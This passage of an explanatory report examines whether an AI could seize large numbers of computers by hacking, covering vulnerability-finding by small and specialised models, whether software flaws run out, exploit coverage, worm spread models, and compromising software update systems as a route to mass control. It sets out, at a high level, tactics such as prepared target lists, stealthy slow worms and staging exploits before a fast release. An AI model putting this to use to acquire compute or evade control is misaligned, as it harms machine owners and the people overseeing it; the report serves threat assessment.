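If small models could hack as well as large ones, a specialised system might need very little computing power. The best-known evidence that they can comes from AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the faulty code and showed it to eight small, cheap models. All eight recognised a flaw in FreeBSD, including one model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Only one model fully worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

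Models that are given the isolated code don't have to find it themselves. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw instead of searching a haystack. Fort later showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and they still reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 trials.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one of them is faulty. A model that always flags the faulty one, but also flags two-thirds of the others, would produce about 6,700 false alarms. The real false-alarm rate would probably be lower, since newly repaired code looks more like faulty code than most functions do. Even a 5% rate would leave about 500 to check.

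Fort accepts that small models need a system around them to choose what to examine and reject false alarms, and argues that building this system is the hard part. AISLE reports that its own system, which uses a range of models, has found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. Aspen Digital describes how Niels Provos similarly used a harness with Anthropic's commercially available models to produce findings like those from Mythos. The Anthropic models were much larger than the smallest ones Fort tested.

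None of this shows that a small model can carry out an attack. Fort asked the models to explain how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave plausible plans, but he did not have them build or run an exploit.

### Models tuned for security

A developer can also specialise the model itself by training it further on security work. Despite its name, the first version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was trained mainly to refuse fewer security requests, and OpenAI did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5 (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber*, 2026). Adepu's *GPT 5.5 Cyber Debuts with Better Security Benchmark Results, Greater Defense Potential* reports that OpenAI described a later version as more capable too. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a score of 81.9% on CyberGym, a benchmark of more than 1,500 old flaws. It is unclear from that score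 alone how much the extra training helped.

IBM's CyberPal 2.0 models are small and specialised. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* reports that they took first and second place at matching flaws to the right category of weakness, ahead of much larger general models. This task is useful to security teams, but it doesn't involve breaking into computers.

The strongest hacking models have come from general training. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, although Bajaj and colleagues describe the model as specialised in security. Anthropic is better placed to know, but the model may still have learned a great deal from security material in its ordinary training data. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI also sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of progress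 in programming and autonomy.

### What specialisation adds today

Specialised tools let a model run its attempts, inspect unfamiliar code and check its results, and they can make attacks cheaper. MAPTA cost about 21 cents per practice website, and Codex cost 27 cents using the same model. Codex cost more than three times as much on a site it failed to hack as on one it hacked, so a harness that gave up sooner on hopeless targets could save an attacker a lot of money across millions of machines.

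A general agent can easily gain these advantages by using the same tools. CheckMate beat unmodified Claude Code, but it also relies on language models, and no comparison so far shows a narrowly trained model carrying out a whole attack better than the best general models. An AI that excels at hacking is therefore less likely to arrive while general AI is still weak. The best hacking system will probably also be good at programming, and so have at least some of the skills needed to use captured computers for AI research.

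However, a general-purpose model as small as the one behind Guan and colleagues' worm might spread widely with the right harness and still be far too weak to improve AI.

To test narrow training fairly, developers could take two copies of the same model, train one heavily on hacking, and have both attack unfamiliar networks with the same tools and budget. The original worry would become much more realistic if a small model trained this way matched the best general models at hacking while remaining poor at AI research. A small model could also run on many more of the machines it captured than a large one could.

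## How common exploitable flaws are and whether they run out

Any hacking AI, specialised or general, needs flaws to exploit. Nobody knows how many a large program contains.

In 2014 Schneier asked whether flaws are sparse or plentiful. Suppose an attacker secretly knows 10 flaws in a program, and the program's maker finds and fixes 10, with each side equally likely to find any of them. If the program has 20 flaws, the maker will fix five of the attacker's 10 on average. If it has 20,000, the maker will almost certainly fix none of them, and the attacker could easily replace any it lost. So fixing 10 flaws makes a program much safer if it has 20, but hardly any safer if it has 20,000.

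The gradual view therefore depends on flaws being sparse, or at least on AI running out of flaws it can find. If flaws are plentiful, weaker attackers and defenders could use up thousands of them and still leave plenty for a stronger AI. Wei Dai's argument is strongest if flaws are plentiful, but it could still hold if they are scarce, as long as the leading AI found flaws that nobody else could.

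### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

One way to estimate how many flaws a program has is to compare what two people find. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one person finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 10 are on both lists. The second person has found 10% of the first person's flaws. If they have also found 10% of all the flaws, the program has 800. The two have found 170 between them, so about 630 remain.

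When the overlap is small, a small difference due to chance changes the estimate a lot. If the two lists had shared five flaws instead of 10, the estimate would have been 1,600.

The method also assumes that the searches are independent, so that a flaw on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption fails when both people use the same AI model. Suppose the program has 100 flaws that the model can find and 10,000 that it can't. Each person finds 80 of the 100, and 64 are on both lists. The formula gives 80 × 80 / 64 = 100, which is correct for the flaws this model can find but misses the 10,000 that a better model might find later. The formula can also overestimate. If one person searches only the network code and the other only the graphics code, their lists will have no flaws in common, and the formula will imply an endless supply even if the program has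 very few.

People using similar tools seem to find the same flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer program curl, writes in *Approaching zero bugs* (2026) that almost every security report the project receives now involves AI. Some of these reports duplicate each other more closely than he thinks human-written ones would.

Another way to judge how common flaws are is to measure how often someone else finds a flaw that its first finder kept secret. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the research institute RAND that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a higher rate, 15 to 20% within a year, for flaws reported in browsers and other popular software. Many people search popular programs for flaws,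 which may explain some of the difference.

These rates determine how long an attacker could keep a stock of exploits. At 5.7% a year, about 75% of the flaws would still be secret after five years, compared with 33% at 20% a year.

A low rate of rediscovery can mean that flaws are plentiful or that few people are looking. Far more people are looking now that AI can help them. Lbath and colleagues report that in October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, within six weeks. Attackers were trying to exploit it before the agreed date for making it public. Linux developers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as if it were already public. Both examples suggest that rediscovery has become faster, though neither gives a new rate. If so, hoarding flaws has become harder, except for an attacker whose AI is well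 ahead of everyone else's.

### Studies from before AI

Researchers were already arguing twenty years ago about whether software runs out of flaws. According to Lbath and colleagues, Rescorla (2005) found no clear sign of this in mature software, while Ozment and Schechter (2006) found that discoveries of flaws in OpenBSD declined after years of audits.

These results may be compatible. OpenBSD's developers were unusually thorough, and a program's flaws will run low only if people remove them faster than programmers add new ones. But the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD in 2026 was already there when Ozment and Schechter published their study. They measured a decline in the flaws that people could find with the methods of the time, and we can't infer from it how many a better searcher would find.

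### The flood of records in 2026

Lbath and colleagues analysed the public catalogue of CVE records up to 31 October 2026. The catalogue gained 89,749 records from January to October, 2.3 times as many as in the same months of 2025. The monthly number rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October, and was still rising at the end of that period.

The flaws were also more serious. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. The share also rose within the same issuers and types of flaw, so changes in who issued the records or in the mix of types don't fully explain the increase. Severe flaws that had been in the code for at least ten years turned up 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025.

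However, one CVE record can cover several flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used to group many of the flaws its own staff found, and its list for Firefox 154 put several of them under a single record (Mozilla, 2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety flaw found internally, which raises the count without any change in the software. They also warn that counts alone are a poor measure of security, because companies don't have to request records for flaws they find themselves.

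Severity was also rising before 2026. With the mix of issuers held fixed, Lbath and colleagues found that the share of flaws rated high or critical was 38% in 2023, 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025. The rise then sped up, and the share reached 57% in July to October 2026.

The figure for old flaws is the most informative and the least complete. Lbath and colleagues could date most of the records for the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3% of the others. Most of the increase in old flaws reflected an increase in records of every kind, though old flaws' share of the dated records rose by 6 to 9 percentage points.

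It is hard to say how much of this AI caused, because most records don't mention any tool. Between 2.4% and 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 credit an AI system. The number of records that companies and projects issued for their own software grew by a factor of 2.8, compared with 1.6 for those issued by outsiders. Lbath and colleagues suggest that the owners of code have gained the most from AI so far, which is encouraging for defenders.

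### Clearing a backlog or dipping into a bottomless supply

The flood of newly found flaws may be a backlog that AI has exposed, which will shrink as people fix them. In March 2026, Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* compared the new discoveries to the early days of fuzzing and predicted a substantial backlog across widely used software. A month later, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argued that defenders could win decisively.

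Mozilla argues that attackers used to benefit from flaws that people could find but machines couldn't. An attacker could pay experts to spend months looking for one such flaw, but a defender couldn't afford to find them all. Mozilla reports that Mythos Preview can find every category of flaw that people can, so finding them has become cheap for defenders too. Even a large program has a finite number of places to look for flaws, so a defender might eventually check them all.

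This argument holds only if human experts can find every flaw that an AI can. If a later AI finds kinds of flaw that no person would, an attacker who gets that AI before defenders do regains the advantage.

The other reading is that fixing flaws one at a time will never remove them all. Stenberg points out that programmers add new flaws when they add features, and sometimes when they fix old flaws. Lbath and colleagues also cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% did not fully remove the flaw.

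Searching for flaws still helps when programmers keep adding new ones. Suppose programmers add 10 flaws to a program every month, and searchers find and fix 10% of those present. The number of flaws settles at 100, where the 10 removed each month balance the 10 added. If better tools let searchers find and fix half of the flaws each month, the number settles at 20, so attackers always have some flaws to choose from, but far fewer.

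The public records so far fit both readings, because the number of flaws found depends on how hard people look. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and gains no new ones. Searchers find 2% of them in the first month, then double their effort every month, which doubles the share of the remaining flaws they find.

| Month | Search effort | Flaws found | Flaws left | Found per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
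| 1 | 1 | 20 | 980 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 39 | 941 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 75 | 866 | 19 |
| 4 | 8 | 138 | 727 | 17 |
| 5 | 16 | 233 | 494 | 15 |
| 6 | 32 | 316 | 178 | 10 |

Someone who saw only the number of flaws found would think the problem was getting worse every month, although 82% of the flaws were gone by the end. The last column shows that the flaws were running out. Nobody publishes those figures for real software, because hardly anyone reports how much they searched.

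The number of people searching is a crude measure of effort. According to Lbath and colleagues, records that named a finder were 2.1 times as numerous from January to October 2026 as a year earlier, while the number of different people and organisations credited in them was 2.6 times as high. The average finder was therefore credited with about a fifth fewer records. That might be an early sign that flaws are running out, but 70% of the credits went to first-time finders, who may have been less practised or less persistent. Fewer than half of all records name a finder.

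Lbath and colleagues conclude that the records so far show no sign of flaws running out in the code they could date. That is fair, but such a sign would be hard to see in a year when so many people began searching.

### What happened in curl and Firefox

Depletion is easier to look for in a single program that people have searched repeatedly. By spring 2026, several AI tools had scanned curl's 176,000 lines of code. These scans led to between 200 and 300 fixes in less than a year, probably including a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026). When Mythos Preview scanned curl in May, it found only one minor flaw. Stenberg thought this was natural, since the earlier tools had found the easy flaws and new ones were slowly becoming harder to find.

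Curl's vulnerabilities didn't seem to be running out during the rest of the year, even though those results look like depletion. Before the end of May, the project had a record 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. Its October release fixed 22 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). By November, curl's developers had confirmed 81 in 2026, compared with the 188 they had published in the project's entire history up to late April.

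One of the 22 was the third flaw since 2021 that the project had rated high severity. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts that Anthropic's new scanning service found it in September. If the flaw was already in the code in May, Mythos Preview missed it. An attacker could use it to run code on a victim's machine, but only if the victim uploaded something to the attacker's server and several other conditions held. Stenberg expects most attempts to just crash the program.

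In November the same service reported another 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Stenberg complains that AI models try an almost infinite number of ways to combine curl's options, including many that no real program would use. A flaw that appears only in one of those unused combinations still needs attention but is of little use to an attacker.

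Curl may therefore have a nearly endless supply of trivial flaws and a small supply of serious ones. Both sides of the dispute could be right about curl, but the serious flaws matter much more for a mass takeover. The counts depend on the maintainers as well as the code. The maintainers have recently become stricter about what qualifies as a vulnerability, and in July 2026 they stopped accepting reports for a month.

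Firefox's flaws have been more serious. In 2025 Mozilla fixed an average of 21.5 security flaws a month. In April 2026 it fixed 423, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). AI found 271 of these. Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity, which generally means that visiting a malicious web page could be enough to trigger them. Some flaws were more than 15 or even 20 years old, according to Techzine's *AI-powered bug detection produces very few false positives*.

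Mozilla used Opus 4.6 to find and fix 22 security flaws in Firefox. The later Mythos Preview then found 12 times as many, so the first search had not come close to finding them all. But Mozilla had also improved its harness, so the increase was not all due to the new model.

The flaws had not run out by the autumn. Firefox 159, released in late October, fixed 167 security flaws, which TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) attributes to searches with OpenAI's tools. At the 2025 rate, that many fixes would have taken nearly eight months. Mozilla was releasing a new version every two weeks by then, so 167 fixes per release would be about 360 a month, slightly below April's record. This release may not be typical, though, and its count may not be comparable with April's.

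After six months of intensive searching, Firefox's developers were still fixing flaws at well above their old rate. This is evidence against the backlog clearing within a few months, but not against it clearing over several years. Most software has had far less attention than Firefox or curl, so its backlog has probably barely begun to shrink.

### Writing software that has fewer flaws

Programmers can also prevent whole kinds of flaw at once. In older languages such as C and C++, a program can write data outside the memory set aside for it, as the print server did with an overlong title. A program can also keep using memory after giving it up, by which time an attacker may have filled it with something else. Curl's serious flaw of 2026 was of this second kind.

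A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents both. It checks the length of the title automatically and rejects a program that might use memory after giving it up. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 defences and rated it strong only for memory-safe languages. As Google wrote more of Android in such languages, the share of Android vulnerabilities involving memory mistakes fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025.

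Memory-safe languages prevent a larger share of flaws in some programs than in others. Stenberg estimates that one would probably have prevented 14 of the 81 flaws that curl's developers confirmed in 2026, or 17%. The other 67 were logic errors that programmers can make in any language, such as sending a password to the wrong server. But the 14 probably accounted for more than 17% of the danger, because the flaws that let an attacker take full control are often memory flaws.

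Rust also lets programmers turn off some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe", which they need in order to control hardware or use older libraries written in C. A mistake in such a section can be as dangerous as one in C.

In April 2026, Mozilla said it couldn't stop everything to rewrite decades of old C++ code, but AI may make such rewrites practical. Stenberg describes a project in which AI agents rewrote curl in Rust in a little over three weeks, at a stated cost of $8,600. They turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. In the same period, curl's developers made about 200 fixes to the original that the copy lacked. Stenberg sees that continuing work as the difficult part, and he has no plans to replace curl. The new code still cost far less to write than most companies would have expected, but somebody has to maintain it and find any new mistakes in it.

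Formal verification goes further than a safer language by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. A test of the print server might try titles of 10, 200 and 5,000 characters, while a proof would cover every possible length. The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel whose developers proved that its code matches its specification and keeps programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission.

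seL4 has only about 10,500 lines of code, which cost roughly $350 to $400 each to write and verify. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines. At the same price per line, verifying Linux would cost $14 billion to $16 billion, and the true figure could be higher because larger programs are harder to verify per line. AI should make the work much cheaper. Lbath and colleagues cite a report from one company that used AI to prove that 239 entry points in 123 software libraries could not crash, though only for inputs up to a certain size. Ruling out crashes is also a much weaker guarantee than the one seL4 has.

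Even a perfect proof depends on its assumptions. If a specification lets anybody with the administrator's password log in, and the maker ships every device with the same password, the program can meet its specification and still let in attackers who know that password. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of data can change bits in the next row, which breaks rules that the software enforces correctly. Owners may have to replace faulty hardware, which takes much longer than installing a patch. Verified programs also usually have to work with unverified ones, and Lbath and colleagues report that when verified systems have failed, it has mostly been at these connections.

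An easier method is to remove code that few people need. Lbath and colleagues cite work that removed 50 to 85% of the code open to attack in Linux kernels by leaving out features a particular machine did not use. Curl's developers are also dropping old features. This removes the code's flaws without anybody having to find them.

### The trend that would settle the matter

Stenberg has proposed two signs that a program is running out of flaws. One is that the flaws people find are increasingly recent, because searchers have already found the old ones. The other is that developers have fewer bugs to fix. In April 2026 he saw neither sign in curl.

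The age of flaws is a better sign of whether they are running out than the number of fixes, because a surge in searching can raise the number of fixes even while flaws are running out. An even better measure would be how many serious flaws a given amount of searching finds in unchanged code. Testers could freeze copies of 50 widely used programs and give each new leading model the same budget to search them. Experts would confirm which flaws could give an attacker control, and the testers would fix those before the next model's turn.

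If three successive models found 200, 100 and 50 serious flaws, and the number kept halving, all later models together would find only about 50 more. If each of the three found 200, there would be no sign that flaws were running out. The gradual view would then depend on defenders getting every new model first and fixing the flaws it found before attackers could use them.

In each round, testers could also give the same programs to leading models from two different companies and compare the flaws they find. If each model found 100 serious flaws and 90 were the same, the overlap formula would give an estimated total of about 111. If only 10 were the same, the estimate would be 1,000. Even that might be too low, because developers train both models on much of the same public code, so their findings would not be fully independent. A small overlap would therefore be strong evidence that flaws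 are plentiful, but a large one might mean only that both models miss the same flaws.

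## How many machines a set of exploits can reach

An attacker with a thousand exploits for one brand of camera can take over only those cameras. So even if software had an endless supply of flaws, an AI that found them might still control only a small part of the world's computers. The number it could control depends on coverage, the share of all machines that its exploits can take over.

### Adding exploits together

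Suppose an attacker has three exploits, which work on 30%, 20% and 10% of the world's machines. If each exploit is for a different operating system, no machine is vulnerable to more than one, and the three together reach 60% of machines.

Suppose the exploits are for a web browser on 30% of machines, a document reader on 20% and a video player on 10%. Some machines will have two or three of these programs. If having one program makes a machine neither more nor less likely to have the others, the share of machines with none of them is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.504, so the exploits reach about 50%. If every machine with the reader or the player also has the browser, they reach only 30%.

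Because of this overlap, each further exploit reaches fewer new machines. If exploits are independent and each works on 5% of machines, an attacker needs 14 to reach half of all machines, 45 to reach 90% and 90 to reach 99%. Real exploits for old flaws probably overlap more, because a machine that has missed one patch has usually missed many.

Exploits can also make each other more useful. For example, an office might have one print server that accepts connections from the internet and 99 computers that accept connections only from inside the building. An attacker with only an exploit for the print server captures one machine, and an attacker with only an exploit for the computers captures none, because the computers refuse outside connections. An attacker with both exploits captures all 100.

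An estimate of coverage therefore has to leave out the machines an attacker cannot reach. If a set of exploits works on 60% of machines but the attacker can reach only half of those, coverage is 30%. If fewer than half of all machines are reachable, no set of exploits can take over most of the world's machines. But the number within reach can grow during an attack, because each captured machine gives the attacker a new place to connect from.

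### How a worm grows

Worms are the best historical test of coverage, because a worm tries its exploits on every machine it can find. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described their growth with an equation that biologists use for epidemics:

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and K is the number of others that one infected machine can find and infect per unit of time at the start. Growth is proportional to a because every infected machine joins the search. It is also proportional to 1 − a because, as the worm spreads, more of its attempts hit machines it already has. The solution is

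a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where T is the time at which the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. The number of infected machines doubles at a steady rate at first, then levels off as the worm runs out of targets. The equation assumes that nobody patches or disconnects a machine during the outbreak, and it ignores firewalls.

The Slammer worm, which attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, shows how fast a worm can spread. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. According to the equation, a worm that grew at this rate from one of 75,000 vulnerable machines would infect half of them in 2.3 minutes and 90% of them within another half minute.

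The real worm passed 90% within ten minutes. It spread more slowly than the equation predicted because its copies sent so much traffic that they clogged the network and slowed each other down. Their combined rate stopped rising after about three minutes, when they were trying more than 55 million addresses a second.

Slammer spread fast because the whole worm fitted into a single message, so a copy could send itself to random addresses without waiting for replies. Early in the outbreak, an average copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second. The internet then had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so about one attempt in 57,000 would hit one of the 75,000 vulnerable machines, and each copy would find a new victim about every 14 seconds. At that rate the number of infected machines would double roughly every ten seconds, which is close to the measured figure. The Code Red worm of 2001, which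 had to wait for replies, took about 37 minutes to double.

### Fast spread, small coverage

The table compares five well-known worms with the number of hosts, meaning computers with an internet address that a survey could find.

| Worm | Machines infected | Share of internet hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red (2001) | 359,000 | 0.3% |
| Slammer (2003) | at least 75,000 | 0.04% |
| Conficker (count from 2009) | 3.5 million | 0.3–1.2% |
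| Mirai (2016) | 600,000 at its peak | 0.06% |
| WannaCry (2017) | more than 200,000 | 0.02% |

*Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) gives the Code Red figure, and *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) gives the Mirai figure. *Conficker's estimated economic cost?* (Webster, 2009) quotes the Conficker figure from the group of experts that fought the worm. The WannaCry figure is an early estimate by the European police agency Europol.

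*Internet growth* lists about 126 million hosts in July 2001, 172 million in January 2003 and 285 million in July 2004. Statista's *Number of worldwide internet hosts in the domain name system (DNS)* (2019) gives 1.01 billion for January 2019. The range for Conficker uses the 2004 and 2019 counts, and the shares for Mirai and WannaCry use the 2019 count.

These shares are rough. ISC eventually stopped its host survey because the results covered only the older kind of internet address and had become increasingly misleading, according to its *Internet Domain Survey* page. The survey also missed most machines on private networks, where WannaCry did much of its damage. Counts of infected machines are unreliable too, because one machine can use several addresses over a few days. But even if every share in the table were ten times too low, the largest would be about 12%.

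Most of these worms stayed small because their exploits worked on only a small part of the internet, not because somebody stopped them. Code Red had found nearly all the servers it was going to find by the time it switched itself off, according to Staniford and colleagues. Many sites began to block Slammer within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable machine. WannaCry is an exception, because a researcher found a way to switch it off on its first day.

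An attacker can also lose machines quickly. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reports that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 cameras, routers and similar devices in its first 20 hours. It peaked at the end of November 2016, and three months later it had about 100,000 devices, one-sixth of its peak. A campaign that needs to hold most of the world's computers at once would have to keep a far larger share of the machines it infects.

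The Morris worm of 1988, the oldest of the famous worms, also has the widest known coverage. A message in NANOG's *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, a mailing-list discussion among network operators, mentions an estimate that it infected 10% of the internet hosts of its day. The internet was tiny then, and the worm had several ways to get into a machine. Some botnets have been larger than any worm in the table. The 30 million machines cited in the 2014 LessWrong argument would have been about 3% of a billion hosts.

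### Forecasts of worse worms

Researchers who studied these outbreaks thought the attackers had been clumsy. Code Red and Slammer chose addresses at random, and most of their attempts went to addresses where nothing vulnerable was running. Staniford and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could list likely targets beforehand and have each copy of the worm pass parts of the list to the machines it infected, so that no two copies tried the same target.

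In their example, the attacker has a list of all 12.6 million web servers and a zero-day for the Microsoft software that 26% of them run. If each copy infects ten more, seven rounds would reach the roughly three million vulnerable servers, which they estimated would take less than 30 seconds. Two years later, Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004) said in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* that this estimate was far too high. In their simulation, a worm like Slammer with a prepared list reached 95% of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds.

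The 2002 paper also described a slow worm that would spread without searching for targets. It would wait for people to visit an infected server or swap files with an infected computer, then copy itself over the connection they had opened. The paper argued that such a worm could take over more than ten million machines through the file-sharing programs of the time, and that it would be hard to notice because it would create almost no unusual traffic.

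These forecasts were mostly about speed and stealth. There were about 147 million internet hosts in January 2002, so the fast worm would have infected about 2% of them and the slow one about 7%. Neither would have reached most computers, because each depended on flaws in one or two kinds of software.

A worm with more exploits could reach more machines. Staniford and colleagues noted that once a worm had infected the machines its first exploit could reach, it could switch to a second and quickly find machines with even a fairly rare flaw, because it would already be searching from so many machines. If each exploit worked on 0.3% of machines, as Code Red's did, and they overlapped only by chance, about 230 would cover half of all machines.

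AI systems now find hundreds of flaws, but the 271 that AI found in Firefox were all in one browser. Exploits for all of them would reach no more machines than one good exploit would. An attacker who wanted to reach a wide range of machines would need to search hundreds of different products, and would need exploits that give control rather than just cause a crash.

An AI might not need to prepare all these exploits in advance. A worm like the one Guan and colleagues tested works out an attack for each machine it targets, so its coverage can grow as it spreads. But their worm took more than 10,000 times as long to double as Slammer did.

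An attacker could combine the two methods by slowly and carefully collecting exploits and lists of targets, then releasing a fast worm that used them. The attacker would not have to break into anything during the slow stage. Staniford and colleagues thought attackers could compile lists of targets with little fear of detection, for example from public surveys or scans spread over several months. However, the longer the preparation took, the more exploits the attacker would lose to patches.

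### Why one flaw can open many machines

A few operating systems run nearly all the world's phones and personal computers. In 2003 the security researcher Dan Geer and six colleagues, including Bruce Schneier, warned that reliance on Microsoft had created a monoculture, like a region planted with a single crop that one disease can ruin. Phones have since added only a little variety. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system, which suggests that having three or four systems instead of one offers little protection against an attacker who can study them all.

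However, two machines with the same operating system can differ enough that an exploit works on only one of them. Code Red II, a separate worm that used the same flaw as Code Red, took control of machines running Windows 2000 but only crashed those running Windows NT. An exploit's coverage is therefore usually smaller than the market share of the product it attacks.

Programs for different systems often contain the same code, because programmers rarely write their own code for tasks like compressing files or transferring data. They use libraries, which are ready-made pieces of software, so the same flaw can turn up in cars, televisions and bank servers. In 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a library that records what a program does, exposed a huge range of products to attack, and many companies didn't know which of theirs contained it.

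A flaw in a shared library isn't exploitable in every product that uses the library. The serious curl flaw of 2026, for example, could harm only people who used curl in a particular way. If 80% of machines have a library but only one in 20 of those uses the faulty feature, the flaw affects 4% of machines. The attacker may also need a different exploit for each product, though an AI could do much of the work of writing them.

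Cloud computing puts many customers' machines under the control of one system. An attacker who takes over the software that runs a company's virtual machines doesn't need to break into each one. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of a year's investigations by Google's security company Mandiant, reports that criminals did this to make every virtual machine on a system unusable at once. They also stole keys from companies that supply online services and used them to get into the systems of those companies' customers.

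### Updates as a way in

Software makers can run new code on millions of computers within minutes, because customers let them install updates automatically. An attacker who took over a maker's update system could do the same without an exploit for the customers' machines.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike showed how many machines one company can reach. It crashed Windows computers around the world, grounding flights and halting hospital work. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. That is still about 24 times as many as Code Red infected in 14 hours, and more than twice the figure for Conficker.

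CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows, which is why the mistake could crash the computer. A malicious update sent the same way could have taken control of it instead. Microsoft's estimate implies there are more than 850 million Windows machines, most of which take updates from Microsoft itself. Apple and Google update most of the world's phones. An attacker who controlled the update systems of these three companies could in principle control most personal computers and phones.

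Spies have used this method on a smaller scale. In 2020 they hid a back door in an update from SolarWinds, which sells software for managing networks, and nearly 18,000 customers installed it. The spies then exploited only a small fraction of those customers.

To capture most computers, an AI might only have to break into a handful of companies that send out software updates, without anyone noticing, rather than into billions of machines of every kind. Those companies are among the best defended in the world. They sign their updates with closely guarded keys, so customers' machines will reject updates from anyone else, and they often send a new version to a small group first. CrowdStrike had not done that with its faulty update. But a gradual release helps only if someone can see the harm, and a hidden back door might not crash anything.

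This route to mass control depends mainly on the modest claim that an AI could break into any one system it chose. The results on Zero Energy make that claim more believable, but they don't show how well an AI would do against Microsoft's or Apple's security teams.

### What keeps machines out of reach

Finding machines has become harder since Slammer because newer internet addresses are too numerous to guess at random. A single home network can have 2^64 of them, and a copy of Slammer trying 4,000 a second would need almost 150 million years to go through them all. A modern worm would have to learn addresses from the machines it captured, for example from their contact lists or records of past connections. The Morris worm did this in 1988, when the internet had too few machines for random guesses to work.

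Firewalls and home routers also refuse most connections from outside, as sceptics pointed out in 2014. The Nimda worm of September 2001 got past many of them because it had about five ways to spread. It attacked web servers directly, sent itself by email, copied itself to shared folders, infected the computers of people who visited websites it had taken over, and used back doors left by earlier worms. Firewalls let email through and left mail servers to remove harmful messages, but those servers could recognise only programs that somebody had already identified. Staniford and colleagues say this left organisations exposed for the first minutes to hours of an outbreak.

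Dividing a network into sections limits what a worm can reach after it gets in. If a company splits 1,000 computers equally into ten sections, a worm that gets into one section can infect 100 machines. To go further, it has to get through the firewalls between sections. One more exploit may be enough to reach the whole company if the firewalls are all the same model, but the worm might need nine more if each section has a different one. Few companies want to maintain ten kinds of firewall, so they often use the same model throughout.

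Kutscher reports that spies target routers and the devices that let employees connect from home, because these usually cannot run the security software that monitors ordinary computers. One back door on such devices stayed in place for nearly 400 days. A firewall with an exploitable flaw can increase an attacker's reach, since it connects to everything it was meant to protect.

A machine that is not connected to anything is much safer, though people can carry a harmful program to it on a memory stick, which is how the Stuxnet worm reached the Iranian centrifuges it damaged. But isolated machines matter little to whether an AI could gain computing power by hacking, because an attacker that infected one could not send it work or get results back. The computers most useful to an AI have fast connections, and isolating them would remove much of their usefulness to their owners.

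### How intruders get in now

Counting only the machines that exploits can reach leaves out attacks through the people who use them. Two large annual reports count how intruders first got in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries. These occurred between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers attacks the company investigated in 2025.

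| How the intruder got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Using stolen passwords or other login details | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% by email, 11% by voice |
| Pretexting (winning trust with an invented story) | 6% | not listed separately |
| Using another attacker's earlier break-in | not listed separately | 10% |

Software flaws are the most common way in, but about two-thirds of intrusions began in some other way. Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) is the first in the report's 19 years to rank flaws first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that the share of intrusions that began with flaws rose from 20% the year before, while the share that began with stolen login details fell from 22%. Part of that fall comes from a change in how Verizon sorts its cases, according to Security Point Break's *The 5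 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). In Mandiant's investigations, flaws have been the most common way in for six years in a row.

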